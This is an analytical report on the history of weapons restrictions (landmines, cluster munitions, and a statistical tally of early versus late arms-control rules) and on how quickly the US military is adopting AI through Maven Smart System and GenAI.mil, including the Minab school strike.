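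In 1991 an American veterans' foundation and a German aid organisation agreed to campaign for a ban on anti-personnel mines. Only 14 states supported a ban at the 1995 conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and the CCW's amended rules of 1996 still allowed the mines. Because the CCW works by consensus, the states that wanted to keep mines could block stronger rules.

Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then bypassed the CCW. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts how Axworthy hosted 50 states and 24 observers in Ottawa in October 1996, and ended the meeting by inviting governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 countries did so. The Mine Ban Treaty took effect on 1 March 1999 and gave members four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their minefields.

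Many of the same campaigners then turned to cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area. Some bomblets fail to explode and later kill people who pick them up or step on them. American and British aircraft dropped about 380,000 bomblets during the Kosovo campaign of 1999. Even at the 5% failure rate that manufacturers specified, about 19,000 would have been left unexploded. In 2008, 94 countries signed a ban, which campaigners had again pursued outside the CCW.

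The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, but the landmine ban still had large effects. Global Rift, citing the campaign's *Landmine Monitor 2026*, reports that 94 countries have together destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines and that 32 have cleared every known minefield on their territory. The treaty may also have influenced countries outside it. The United States long wanted mines to defend South Korea, but Abramson notes in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) that after the ban it produced no new ones and used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002. The treaty is probably not the only reason for this restraint, since the United States fought few wars in those years that required it to hold a long front.

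Both bans left armies with alternatives. The landmine treaty permits anti-vehicle mines, including those with devices that can kill someone who tries to move them. The cluster munitions treaty exempts weapons that carry fewer than ten bomblets if each bomblet weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and attack a single target, and meets further safety conditions. The negotiators accepted bomblets that find their own targets as the humane replacement for those that fall at random. Anyone hoping to extend these treaties to autonomous weapons would have to deal with that exemption.

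### What the late bans have in common

Visible harm helped efforts to restrict gas and landmines. Soldiers came home from the First World War with ruined lungs, and campaigners could introduce ministers to people who had lost legs to mines. But visible harm is not enough by itself, since the sinking of the *Lusitania* did not lead to a ban on submarines. The United States gave up its biological weapons programme even though it had produced no war victims for the public to see, so visible harm isn't always necessary either.

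Governments also gave up weapons for which they had substitutes. Armies had high explosives instead of gas, and the United States had nuclear weapons instead of biological ones. These substitutes explain much of why governments could accept the bans, but they also mean that the bans reduced military power less than their titles suggest.

Campaigners' favourite lesson is to leave any forum where one country can block a treaty, but it rests only on landmines and cluster munitions. Diplomats negotiated the chemical weapons ban in the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus, and succeeded because Washington and Moscow both wanted a deal. Moving the landmine negotiations out of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) let supporters of a ban write a strong treaty quickly, but without the countries with the most powerful armed forces. That was tolerable because a country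 that clears its own minefields protects its own farmers, whatever China does. The same approach would work less well for a weapon that states keep mainly because their rivals have it.

The most consistent feature of these cases is that the countries that signed relied little on the weapon. This was true of gas, germs, landmines and cluster munitions, but not of submarines or MIRVs. Japan's earlier experience with guns suggests that reliance can fall even after a weapon has spread. Tens of thousands of Japanese soldiers carried guns when Japan invaded Korea in 1592. The Tokugawa government, which took power in 1603, ended the country's civil wars, moved the gunsmiths to one city and paid them whether or not they made guns. Japan largely ignored firearms for 250 years, until an American fleet arrived in 1853. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this mainly to Japan's lack of serious enemies, which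 left no battles in which guns would have helped.

England had enemies, and its restriction on guns did not last. In 1523 Henry VIII barred anyone earning less than £100 a year from owning one. Twenty years later he went to war with France and opened gun ownership to every male aged 16 or over.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Five European countries have made a similar reversal. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced that they would recommend leaving the Mine Ban Treaty because of the growing threat from Russia and Belarus (Liang, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*, 2025). Finland followed. Lithuania had already left the Convention on Cluster Munitions earlier in March, a withdrawal that the *Statement of the 13MSP Presidency on Lithuania’s effective withdrawal* (2025) called unprecedented.

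| Country | Treaty | Notice given | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | Landmines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Landmines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Landmines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

These governments came to value mines more, as a way to slow infantry, because their estimate of the chance of a Russian invasion had changed, not because they had learned anything new about the weapon. Lithuania's defence minister, Laurynas Kasčiūnas, told parliament it would be very wrong for a country preparing its defence to announce which weapons it would not use. Ukrinform's *Lithuania pulls from convention banning cluster munitions* adds that Lithuania and Norway were the only NATO members bordering Russia that belonged to the cluster munitions convention,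 so the treaty had barred Lithuania from holding a weapon that most NATO members on Russia's border were free to hold.

Ukraine, also a party to the landmine treaty, could not leave in the same way. A withdrawal takes six months, and a country that is at war when they end stays bound until the war is over. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension. The drafters presumably wanted the wartime clause to stop governments from dropping the ban just when it mattered. But it also gives a government that fears an invasion a reason to leave while still at peace, as all five countries that withdrew did.

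The United States, the largest military power outside the treaty, has also loosened its policy. According to Abramson, defence secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo on 2 December 2025 that removed the geographic limits on American use of mines and let commanders decide when to use self-deactivating types that the treaty still bans.

The treaty has not collapsed. Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that Lebanon joined on 1 May 2026, with effect from 1 November, after years of citing its security situation as an obstacle. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) puts the membership at 162 countries. It also reports that mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025. The withdrawals can't explain that figure, because Myanmar and Syria accounted for about half of it and the first withdrawals took effect only in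 the last week of the year.

Still, the five countries that left include several of the members most likely to have to fight a large land war. The treaty has kept the members that find it easy to obey but lost some that it seriously constrained. This fits the usefulness view, and it shows that a weapon can become hard to restrict again even after countries have signed a ban.

Reversing the ban took less than a year from the ministers' recommendation to the last exit, but rebuilding the capability may take longer. Erling, Florkiewicz and Charlish report in *Poland can mine border within 48 hours after Ottawa Convention exit* (2026) that Poland had destroyed its stock of anti-personnel mines and planned to produce them for the first time since the Cold War. Finland and Lithuania also plan to manufacture them. The time needed to rebuild a stockpile gives diplomats some time to change a government's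 mind. A ban on targeting software would give them less, because a government that kept a copy could reinstall it within days, though its officers would have to relearn how to use it.

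## What a count of the cases shows

The cases so far show that a restriction can succeed or fail at any stage of a weapon's adoption, but not how often each happens. Scharre and Lamberth's longer list of attempts to control weapons is a better guide to frequency. Their table, at the end of their paper, runs from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 cluster munitions treaty. It gives the weapon, the year, the type of rule and a short verdict for each attempt, and 37 of its entries date from 1868 or later.

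Scharre and Lamberth call a rule successful if it restrained what states did. They did not sort the entries by timing, so the early and late labels below are this report's own, and a reasonable person could label several entries differently.

### How the coding works

A rule counts as late if armed forces had already used the weapon widely in war when states first proposed or agreed on the rule. Otherwise it counts as early. For weapons that states keep mainly to deter others, such as nuclear missiles, a rule also counts as late if many were already in service. A rule that keeps weapons out of a place counts as early if nobody had yet put them there. If an entry covers several agreements, its date is that of the oldest one that dealt with the weapon.

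Four entries are doubtful, and the table codes all of them as early:

- **Expanding bullets.** Britain had used them before the 1899 ban, but only in a few colonial campaigns.
- **Environmental weapons.** The United States seeded clouds over enemy supply routes during the Vietnam War, before the ban of 1976.
- **Missile defences.** Both superpowers had started building them by 1972, but neither had many interceptors.
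- **Anti-satellite weapons.** Both superpowers demonstrated them, then cancelled their programmes in the 1980s without deploying them widely.

A rule counts here as a full success if Scharre and Lamberth call it successful and mention no violations, collapse or current threat. It counts as a partial success if they call it mixed or generally successful, or if it worked for a time and then lapsed. The 1868 ban on explosive bullets is a partial success because armies now use tracer rounds and small grenades that it technically forbids, though they have mostly avoided bullets meant to explode inside a person.

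| Outcome | Early rules (17) | Late rules (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Success | **10:** expanding bullets* (1899), weapons in Antarctica (1959), weapons of mass destruction in space (1967), weapons on the moon (1967), nuclear-free zones (from 1967), nuclear weapons on the seabed (1971), neutron bombs (1970s), environmental weapons* (1976), fragments X-rays cannot detect (1980), blinding lasers (1995) | **3:** poison (1899), sawback bayonets (First World War), numbers of nuclear weapons and launchers (from 1972) |
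| Partial success | **4:** explosive bullets (1868), bombing from balloons (1899), missile defences* (1972), anti-satellite weapons* (1970s–80s) | **15:** weapons causing superfluous injury (1899), size of navies (1922), use of gas and germs (1925), nuclear tests (1963), spread of nuclear weapons (1970), biological weapons (1972), incendiary weapons (1980), chemical and biological exports (1985), intermediate-range missiles (1987), missile exports (1987), conventional forces in Europe (1991), chemical weapons (1993), conventional arms exports (1996), landmine ban (1997), cluster munitions (2008) |
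| Failure | **3:** gas shells (1899), submarine ban (1899), bombing of undefended cities (1907) | **2:** submarine attacks on merchant ships (1930), landmine rules (1980) |

*Doubtful timing.

Early rules succeeded fully in 59% of cases and late rules in only 15%. Most late rules succeeded partially, meaning that they mostly worked but had some violators. Early rules also failed outright slightly more often than late ones, at 18% against 10%, so late rules come out ahead if partial successes count as successes.

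### How much the result depends on the coding

| Version of the count | Early rules that fully succeeded | Late rules that fully succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| As coded above | 10 of 17 (59%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Four doubtful entries moved to late | 8 of 13 (62%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Rules about places left out | 5 of 12 (42%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Both of these changes | 3 of 8 (38%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
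| "Generally" or "largely" successful rules counted as full successes | 10 of 17 (59%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |

Moving the doubtful entries barely changes the early group's success rate, because the group loses two successes and two partial successes.

The five rules about places matter much more. Without them, and with the doubtful entries moved, the early group has only eight rules and three successes. A gap of that size could easily be luck. If eight of those 32 entries were labelled "early" at random, three or more of the eight successes would get the label about 31% of the time. The same test on the original coding gives less than 1%, but even that figure overstates the evidence, because the entries aren't independent. The Outer Space Treaty alone accounts for two of the early successes, and chemical weapons appear in four entries.

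The gap disappears if rules with a few violators count as successes. All nine rules in this group are late ones. This could mean that late rules are weaker, or that more states were tempted to break them. For example, no state has broken the ban on weapons on the moon, but states have had little reason to.

People also disagree about the verdicts. Scharre and Lamberth call the Chemical Weapons Convention generally successful, yet Syria used chemical weapons hundreds of times after signing it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023) notes that the US State Department has repeatedly raised concerns about Russian compliance with the bans on chemical and biological weapons and with a moratorium on nuclear tests. The National Institute for Public Policy holds that for a century arms control has predictably put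 the United States at a disadvantage. Scoring agreements by whether they helped the United States would produce a very different table.

Some verdicts have also become outdated since 2022. Scharre and Lamberth counted the limits on American and Russian nuclear arsenals as a success, but the last of those treaties, New START, expired on 5 February 2026, according to IASPoint's *Arms Control*. If that entry is changed to a partial success, only two of the 20 late rules have fully succeeded. Any early rule in the table could also be downgraded later. The ban on blinding lasers, for example, is only 31 years old.

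### Bans and rules on use

The type of rule predicts outright failure better than its timing does. Each cell in the next table gives the number of successes, partial successes and failures, in that order.

| Type of rule | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on using, holding or deploying a weapon | 10, 3, 2 | 2, 7, 0 |
| Rules on how armies may use a weapon | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 |
| Limits on numbers, tests or spread | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 7, 0 |

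Three of the four rules on how armies may use a weapon failed, and the fourth, on incendiary weapons, had mixed results. Only two of the 24 bans failed, and one of those, the proposed ban on submarines, never came into force. Four cases are too few to prove much, but they fit Scharre and Lamberth's view that bans hold better than rules on use in wartime.

Acting early still has an advantage when the types are separated. Among bans, 67% of early ones fully succeeded, compared with 22% of late ones. But none of the nine late bans failed outright. If adoption made restriction nearly impossible, some of them should have failed outright once states tried to enforce them.

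But that is weaker evidence against a closing window than it looks, because states had consented to almost every rule in the table. A weapon that armies refused to discuss giving up would not appear there.

### Why early rules may succeed for other reasons

A higher success rate for early rules would not prove that acting early caused the success. One reason is that, as Watts points out, many undeployed weapons are easy to ban anyway. An example is the ban on fragments that X-rays can't detect. Scharre and Lamberth note that a bullet that leaves glass in the body disables a soldier no better than an ordinary one, so armies gave up almost nothing. Armies would probably have accepted the same ban fifty years later.

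The rules about places have the same problem. During the seabed talks, the Soviet Union wanted to ban all military uses, but the United States refused to give up the sensors it had on the ocean floor for tracking submarines. The United States also thought a nuclear base on the seabed would be too large and elaborate to hide. The final treaty banned nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction there, which nobody had installed, and allowed the sensors. The treaty counts as an early success, but it also supports the argument that adoption closes the window, because the negotiators couldn't restrict the equipment already in use. That equipment was also the more useful kind, so the usefulness view explains the outcome equally well.

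Ease of monitoring matters too. Coe and Vaynman found that most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor without the other's help. If new weapons are sometimes easier to monitor, as missiles with several warheads were during their first flight tests, early rules could succeed more often for that reason alone.

Failed proposals also leave fewer records than treaties. Scharre and Lamberth's table includes the proposed submarine ban but omits three other failures: the American plan of 1932 to abolish bombers, the missile freeze of 1964 and the competing MIRV proposals of 1970. Ideas that a defence ministry rejected before any diplomat heard of them would be even harder to find. These gaps could distort the comparison in either direction, since early proposals may go unrecorded because nobody takes the weapon seriously yet, while later in a weapon's development people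 may not bother to propose limits at all.

Two accounts of anti-satellite weapons differ because they count different things, though both are accurate for the same period. Scharre and Lamberth record a partial success because both superpowers held back without a treaty, while Vaynman and Volpe record no agreement because the treaty talks failed.

### How long late restrictions took

Only seven of the late rules concern weapons with a reasonably clear date of first wide use in war. For landmines, incendiaries and cluster munitions, the dates below begin with the start of the Second World War.

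| Rule | Wide use from | Agreed | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on using gas | 1915 | 1925 | 10 |
| Rules on submarine attacks | 1915 | 1930 | 15 |
| Rules on landmines | 1939 | 1980 | 41 |
| Rules on incendiary weapons | 1939 | 1980 | 41 |
| Landmine ban | 1939 | 1997 | 58 |
| Cluster munitions ban | 1939 | 2008 | 69 |
| Ban on possessing chemical weapons | 1915 | 1993 | 78 |

Most of the other late rules have no useful starting date, because militaries have had poison and warships for centuries. The partial test ban came 18 years after the first nuclear bomb, and the first limits on missile launchers came 27 years after it. The shortest gap was for the sawback bayonet, which Germany withdrew during the First World War after hearing that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers caught with one.

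The mean of the seven waits is about 45 years. The dates are uncertain, and the mean falls to 41 if wide use of cluster munitions began with the American bombing of Indochina in the mid-1960s. The mean includes only weapons that states eventually restricted, so it doesn't show that governments have decades to act. The Council on Foreign Relations gives cyberweapons and hypersonic missiles as examples of weapons that no international agreement yet covers. Their waits have no end date, so they can't enter the average, a problem statisticians call censoring.

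Suppose ten weapons come into wide use in the same year. States restrict five of them, after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 years, and the other five are still unrestricted after 60. The mean time to restriction for the first five is 30 years, but states restricted only three of the ten weapons, or 30%, within 30 years. Someone who counted only the restricted weapons would put that share at 60%.

The mean also grows as slower cases finish. An observer in 1940 who averaged the first two waits in the table would have got about 13 years. By 1990 the average was 27, and treaties since then have raised it to 45. This rise doesn't mean that restriction was getting slower, because the long waits could not appear in the data until enough time had passed.

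If the window closes, a weapon's chance of being restricted in any given year should be lower the longer ago armies adopted it. Testing this would require a list of every weapon that armies adopted, including those never restricted, with adoption dates.

### Other data sets

No published statistical study seems to compare the success of early and late weapons rules. Canfil's data on anticipatory agreements come closest in subject. Other researchers have collected more agreements than Scharre and Lamberth but asked different questions. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement*, for example, uses about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 to study when rivals reach agreements and how much monitoring they accept.

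Kreps's data set in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* would help fill in the failed proposals missing from the count. It covers every agreement proposed since 1945 and gives the dates of signature and entry into force where they exist. Somebody would still have to add the date when armies adopted each weapon.

Two studies of Europe do measure success. *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* compares 22 cases since the First World War to find which combinations of conditions go with success or failure. The four conditions are great-power rivalry, limits on national forces, demilitarised areas and delegation, in which the parties hand tasks such as monitoring to outsiders, so timing is not included. In a dissertation at Leiden University, Lippert found that delegation as a whole correlated only weakly with success, but that agreements involving third-party states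 or international organisations did much better. Budlong (2021), in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control*, asks whether an agreement's design makes it last longer, which is also a question about the treaty rather than about how far armies had adopted the weapon.

Vaynman and Volpe's data are the most useful for the argument about adoption because they include technologies that states never limited. Vaynman and Volpe divide 24 technologies into 29 episodes, such as space technology before and after 1970, and rate how widely armed forces used each one. States reached an agreement in 22 episodes and failed to reach one in the other seven. The next table is a new tally that groups the episodes by these ratings and shows how many in each group led to an agreement.

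| | Narrow military use | Wide military use |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell from civilian technology | 3 of 3 | 15 of 15 |
| Hard to tell from civilian technology | 4 of 7 | 0 of 4 |

Wide military use did not by itself prevent agreement. States reached agreements on 15 of the 19 widely used technologies (79%) and on seven of the ten narrowly used ones (70%). They failed to agree on a widely used technology only when its military version was also hard to tell from its civilian one. The four technologies that met both conditions were cyberweapons, drones since 2006, satellites since 1970 and motor vehicles.

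These numbers should also be read with caution, because Vaynman and Volpe count agreements whether or not they succeeded, including terms that victors imposed on defeated countries. Nobody tried very hard to ban military lorries, so the lack of a ban doesn't show that one would have failed. Their ratings measure how many jobs a technology does and how cheaply, but not how much worse an army would fight without it.

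Military AI may not fit their data. In an online appendix, Vaynman and Volpe explain that they left out components, production methods and technologies that only improve other weapons, such as satellite navigation. Software that proposes targets to an artillery headquarters would probably fall into the last group. The appendix gives sample ratings for 12 of the excluded technologies, including semiconductors and high-performance computers. Ten of the 12 are both widely used and hard to distinguish from civilian technology, the combination with the worst record in the table. States have never seriously considered limiting most of them, though Vaynman and Volpe think this is partly because states had little to gain.

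## How fast military AI is being integrated

Armies can install software on every computer in a headquarters within a day, whereas laying their minefields took decades. They take longer to become dependent on the software, and outsiders have to judge how long from contracts, memos and officials' remarks. The fullest public record is of Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir built and US forces use to find and strike targets. It resembles the imagined artillery tool, but on a far larger scale.

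### Project Maven from 2017 to 2026

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Google helped at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place, according to the CSIS explainer *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Maven's first algorithms went from training to live use in under a year, according to Kreps (2025) in *AI on the Frontline*.

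In the present Maven system, AI models scan live drone and satellite feeds and put a yellow box around anything that might be a target. An officer selects a box, and the software proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could attack it. The officer compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Before Maven, people moved each detection by hand through eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the marine colonel who first directed the project, has said analysts spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it.

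| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2017 | The Pentagon founds Project Maven |
| November 2023 | One part of Maven gets a permanent place in the budget |
| May 2024 | Palantir wins a five-year contract worth up to $480 million, covering five commands |
| March 2025 | NATO buys its own version |
| May 2025 | The contract ceiling rises to nearly $1.3 billion; Maven has over 20,000 users |
| January 2026 | About 50,000 users |
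| 28 February 2026 | The war on Iran begins |
| 9 March 2026 | The Pentagon orders a permanent budget line for the Palantir system |
| September 2026 | Over 100,000 users |
| October 2026 | The Marine Corps opens Maven to all its commands |
| November 2026 | Poland signs a contract for Maven |

The Pentagon calls a project a programme of record once it has its own budget line and a place in the five-year spending plan. The agency that analyses satellite imagery for the armed forces gave its part of Maven that status in November 2023, according to the encyclopedia entry *Project Maven*. On 9 March 2026, the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, told officials to make Palantir's Maven platform a programme of record by the end of September. Virginia Burger, an analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called this "as permanent a position as a program can get" in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s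 new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026).

Unlike the imagined tool, Maven was widely used before it had a budget line. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every US combatant command already used the system by the time of Feinberg's memo. Emelia Probasco, a former navy officer at Georgetown University, thinks Maven grew so fast because it had so little structure, and that it would have grown less as a programme of record. A legislator who waited for a budget line before asking questions would have been asking about a system already used in war.

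Palantir claims that the number of Maven Smart System users has doubled every six months for more than two years. Official figures show a similar rate, with growth from 20,000 to 100,000 users in sixteen months, or a doubling about every seven months. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a Pentagon research official, links the latest growth to the war on Iran. But the number of users grew by a factor of about 2.5 in the eight months before January 2026 and roughly doubled in the following eight months. Going by these round numbers, the war sustained the growth but did not speed it up.

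Allies and smaller services have followed. NATO bought Maven on 25 March 2025 and planned to use it within 30 days (*Project Maven*, another version of the encyclopedia entry). The Marine Corps' wider licences start on 1 October 2026 (Vincent 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*) and cover every command (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Poland's contract came at the end of November (Adamowski 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). Washington would now have more allies to consult before giving up Maven.

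User accounts are a crude measure of dependence, because some people log in once a month and others plan strikes all day. A better measure is how many staff an army would need to do the same work without the tool. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people at the US 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the cell that ran urgent strikes in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. On those numbers, a corps that lost Maven would need about a hundred times the staff to keep up its pace. That is probably too high. Kreps warns that exercises can make a tool look better than it is, and twenty years of ordinary progress in computers and networks must account for some of the difference. But even if the true ratio were ten to one, the corps would be short about 180 trained people.

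### The war on Iran and the Minab school

CSIS credits Maven with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times what was possible before. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, later gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. These figures show heavy use, but they depend on how many aircraft and missiles were in range, so they don't measure how many strikes would have gone ahead without Maven.

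On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children.

People disagree about AI's role in the strike on the Iranian school. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. According to a summary of Bloomberg's investigation in a partisan newsletter, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. The newsletter's headline mentions only AI, though the officials named several causes. David Petraeus, a retired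 general who once led US Central Command, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision.

Both accounts could be true, since a human may have approved a bad recommendation. Settling the matter would require knowing how long the reviewer had, what the screen showed, and whether an analyst working from the same old images without Maven would have made the same mistake. The Pentagon presumably knows, having opened an investigation in March. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reports that the results had not come out months later. They were still unpublished in late October.

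After the deadly school strike in Minab, Iran, the best-known failure of military AI so far, US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), from the small news site The Yeshiva World. This makes sense if the problem was stale intelligence and too few people to check it, but it also gives AI another job that people used to do. Campaigners usually count on a disaster to make restrictions possible, and in this case the military responded by using more AI.

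### The AI Acceleration Strategy

Seven weeks before the war, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, adopted its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. In the six-page memo, dated 9 January, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and "therefore speed wins", and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

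Several of Hegseth's orders would deepen dependence on AI if commanders carried them out. In the clearest example, he told the Pentagon's cost-assessment office to review exercises and experiments that "do not meaningfully incorporate AI and autonomous capabilities" for "resourcing adjustment". A review may not lead to cuts, but officers planning next year's exercises can infer that leaving out AI puts their budgets at risk. That discourages practice without AI, which would help an army keep its older skills. A commander could get round this by running an exercise with AI and switching it off for the last two days.

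Hegseth also ordered measurements of how much people use each AI system and what it does for their missions, and wrote that future funding would depend mainly on the results. This nearly builds Arthur's increasing returns into the budget, because a tool with many users gets more money, improves, and attracts more users. The effect on missions is supposed to count too, but it is much harder to measure than logins.

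Hegseth also wanted staff to imagine how they would have designed their procedures and tactics if today's AI had been available, and then to rebuild them that way rather than just add AI to existing routines. Each service chief and combatant commander had 30 days to appoint someone to develop AI alongside ways of fighting. In Plummer's terms, Hegseth chose to redesign the forces around AI.

Some of the orders make it easier to change suppliers. Programme managers must buy systems with open, modular designs, so that another company can replace a component without the main contractor's help. But Hegseth also gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. That ruled out restrictions that suppliers write into their own terms, and the same demand led the Pentagon to remove Anthropic's models.

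A new Pentagon board can waive any internal requirement that slows AI adoption, including testing rules, unless the requirement comes from a statute. Anyone who wants a lasting restriction therefore has to get it through Congress.

An order to adopt AI quickly is weak evidence that an organisation will do so. Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on 9 February 2026 that ChatGPT was coming to the Pentagon's staff. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that it arrived on 31 August, 203 days later, "after months of security testing". The two periods are not directly comparable, since installing a company's first product takes more work than updating it, but the wait was still far longer than 30 days.

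### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is a portal that offers commercial AI models to some three million troops, civilian staff and contractors. It opened with Google's Gemini on 9 December 2025, as announced in the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). ChatGPT and Grok were both added on the same day in August.

About 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began. DefenseScoop reported that GenAI.mil had 1.1 million users within eight weeks of its launch, and *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (DefenseScoop, 2026) put the total at 1.5 million by June. By 22 September it was 1.7 million. The portal therefore gained about 20,000 users a day in its first eight weeks and about 2,600 a day from then until 22 September. Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham,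 2026) quoted an official giving that weekly figure, which can't be right if only 1.7 million people had ever used the portal. The officials may have been counting different things, or one of them may have had an old figure.

Roughly 500,000 people, or one in six of the staff, use generative AI nearly every day, according to Mazol in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). Hegseth emailed everyone on the first day to promote the GenAI.mil portal, according to Joint Base San Antonio. Some users had little choice, since one official has told subordinates not to bring in any work that they haven't run through AI at least once.

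*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the portal, GenAI.mil, handles sensitive but unclassified material and is used for tasks such as planning, logistics and travel forms. Mazol wants to put the same models on the secret and top secret networks too. For now, a ban on GenAI.mil would inconvenience half a million people and slow down a lot of paperwork, but brigades could still fight. Maven has about a seventeenth as many users but would be far harder to give up. The headline numbers for military AI therefore mostly count uses that do less to close the window for restrictions.

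### Doctrine comes after use

According to Kreps, armies used to wait for doctrine to change before relying on a new weapon. Engineers had workable laser-guided bombs during the Vietnam War and early networks for managing naval battles during the Cold War, but long testing, quarrels between the services and slow changes in doctrine kept both in trials or minor roles for years. Doctrine still changes slowly, but AI now reaches combat within months, so armies rely on it before the doctrine is ready.

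Probasco explains that the services don't start formal work on doctrine, training and organisation until there is a programme of record, which for Palantir's Maven Smart System meant March 2026 at the earliest. On 20 February, eight days before the war, a joint doctrine team chief from the National Guard Bureau was taking a class in Virginia on how to use the system, according to a photo caption in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026).

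The written commitments so far are mostly orders and plans. DefenseScoop reports that the Marine Corps now requires its units to send situation reports through an app inside Maven. The Coast Guard has included Maven in its long-term plan (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*). Neither is doctrine in the strict sense, but marines who have to file reports through Maven still depend on it.

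Writers of future military manuals will have trouble keeping up with new models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, says that the leading AI company changes every month, maybe every week. If the department met Hegseth's target and took a new model each month, it would go through two dozen models in the life of a manual that stayed in force for only two years. The manual's writers couldn't describe the current model's errors and could assume only that some model would be available. Such doctrine commits an army to the capability while leaving it free to change the supplier.

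Kreps suggests rules based on the software's confidence, which might last longer. An officer could act at once on a high-confidence identification, send a medium-confidence one for human review, and collect more intelligence on a low-confidence one. The wording of these rules could stay the same when the model changes, but someone would have to retest the thresholds with each update, because a 90% score from the new model might mean something different from 90% from the old one. NATO has an early version of this problem, because its members already apply different thresholds to their AI systems and could interpret the same data differently.

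Other countries have also fielded systems before writing the rules for using them. India deployed its Akashteer air-defence system in 2024 before it had finished the operating procedures. Ukraine's developers update Delta, the army's battle-management system, while units are using it in combat, and release changes within days. A government can still act late against a tool its soldiers adopted on their own. Ukrainian troops had been coordinating on Telegram and WhatsApp, and in September 2024 the government banned Telegram on state-issued devices because Russia could use it to track the troops.

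The comparison with China matters most to Washington and is the hardest to make. *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* (Sullivan, 2026) lists China among the countries racing to integrate military AI but gives no dates or figures for its progress. Hegseth's case for speed depends on how fast rivals are moving, which the public has to take on trust.

### The dispute over speed

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who study the limits of AI, argue that it is a "normal" technology like electricity. They expect it to spread gradually because organisations avoid risk, regulation slows adoption, and changing how people work is expensive. Sullivan, a law professor at the US military academy at West Point, replies that these constraints don't slow armies in the same way. A hospital that adopts a bad tool gets sued, but when an army adopts one, taxpayers pay for it or civilians near the target are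 harmed, and secrecy keeps outsiders from finding out. Armies also fear that a rival will adopt AI first.

Sullivan's most striking figure is that Israeli forces went from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day, a more than 700-fold increase, with the help of AI systems called Lavender and the Gospel. Sullivan admits that outsiders can't judge how good the targets were, so the figure mainly shows speed. Another example is a Ukrainian programme that invites foreign companies to test weapons at the front. Its director advertises that they don't have to wait months for permits.

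Narayanan and Kapoor had already set military AI apart as a case with "unique dynamics", so Sullivan disagrees with them less than it may seem and is mostly adding detail to their exception.

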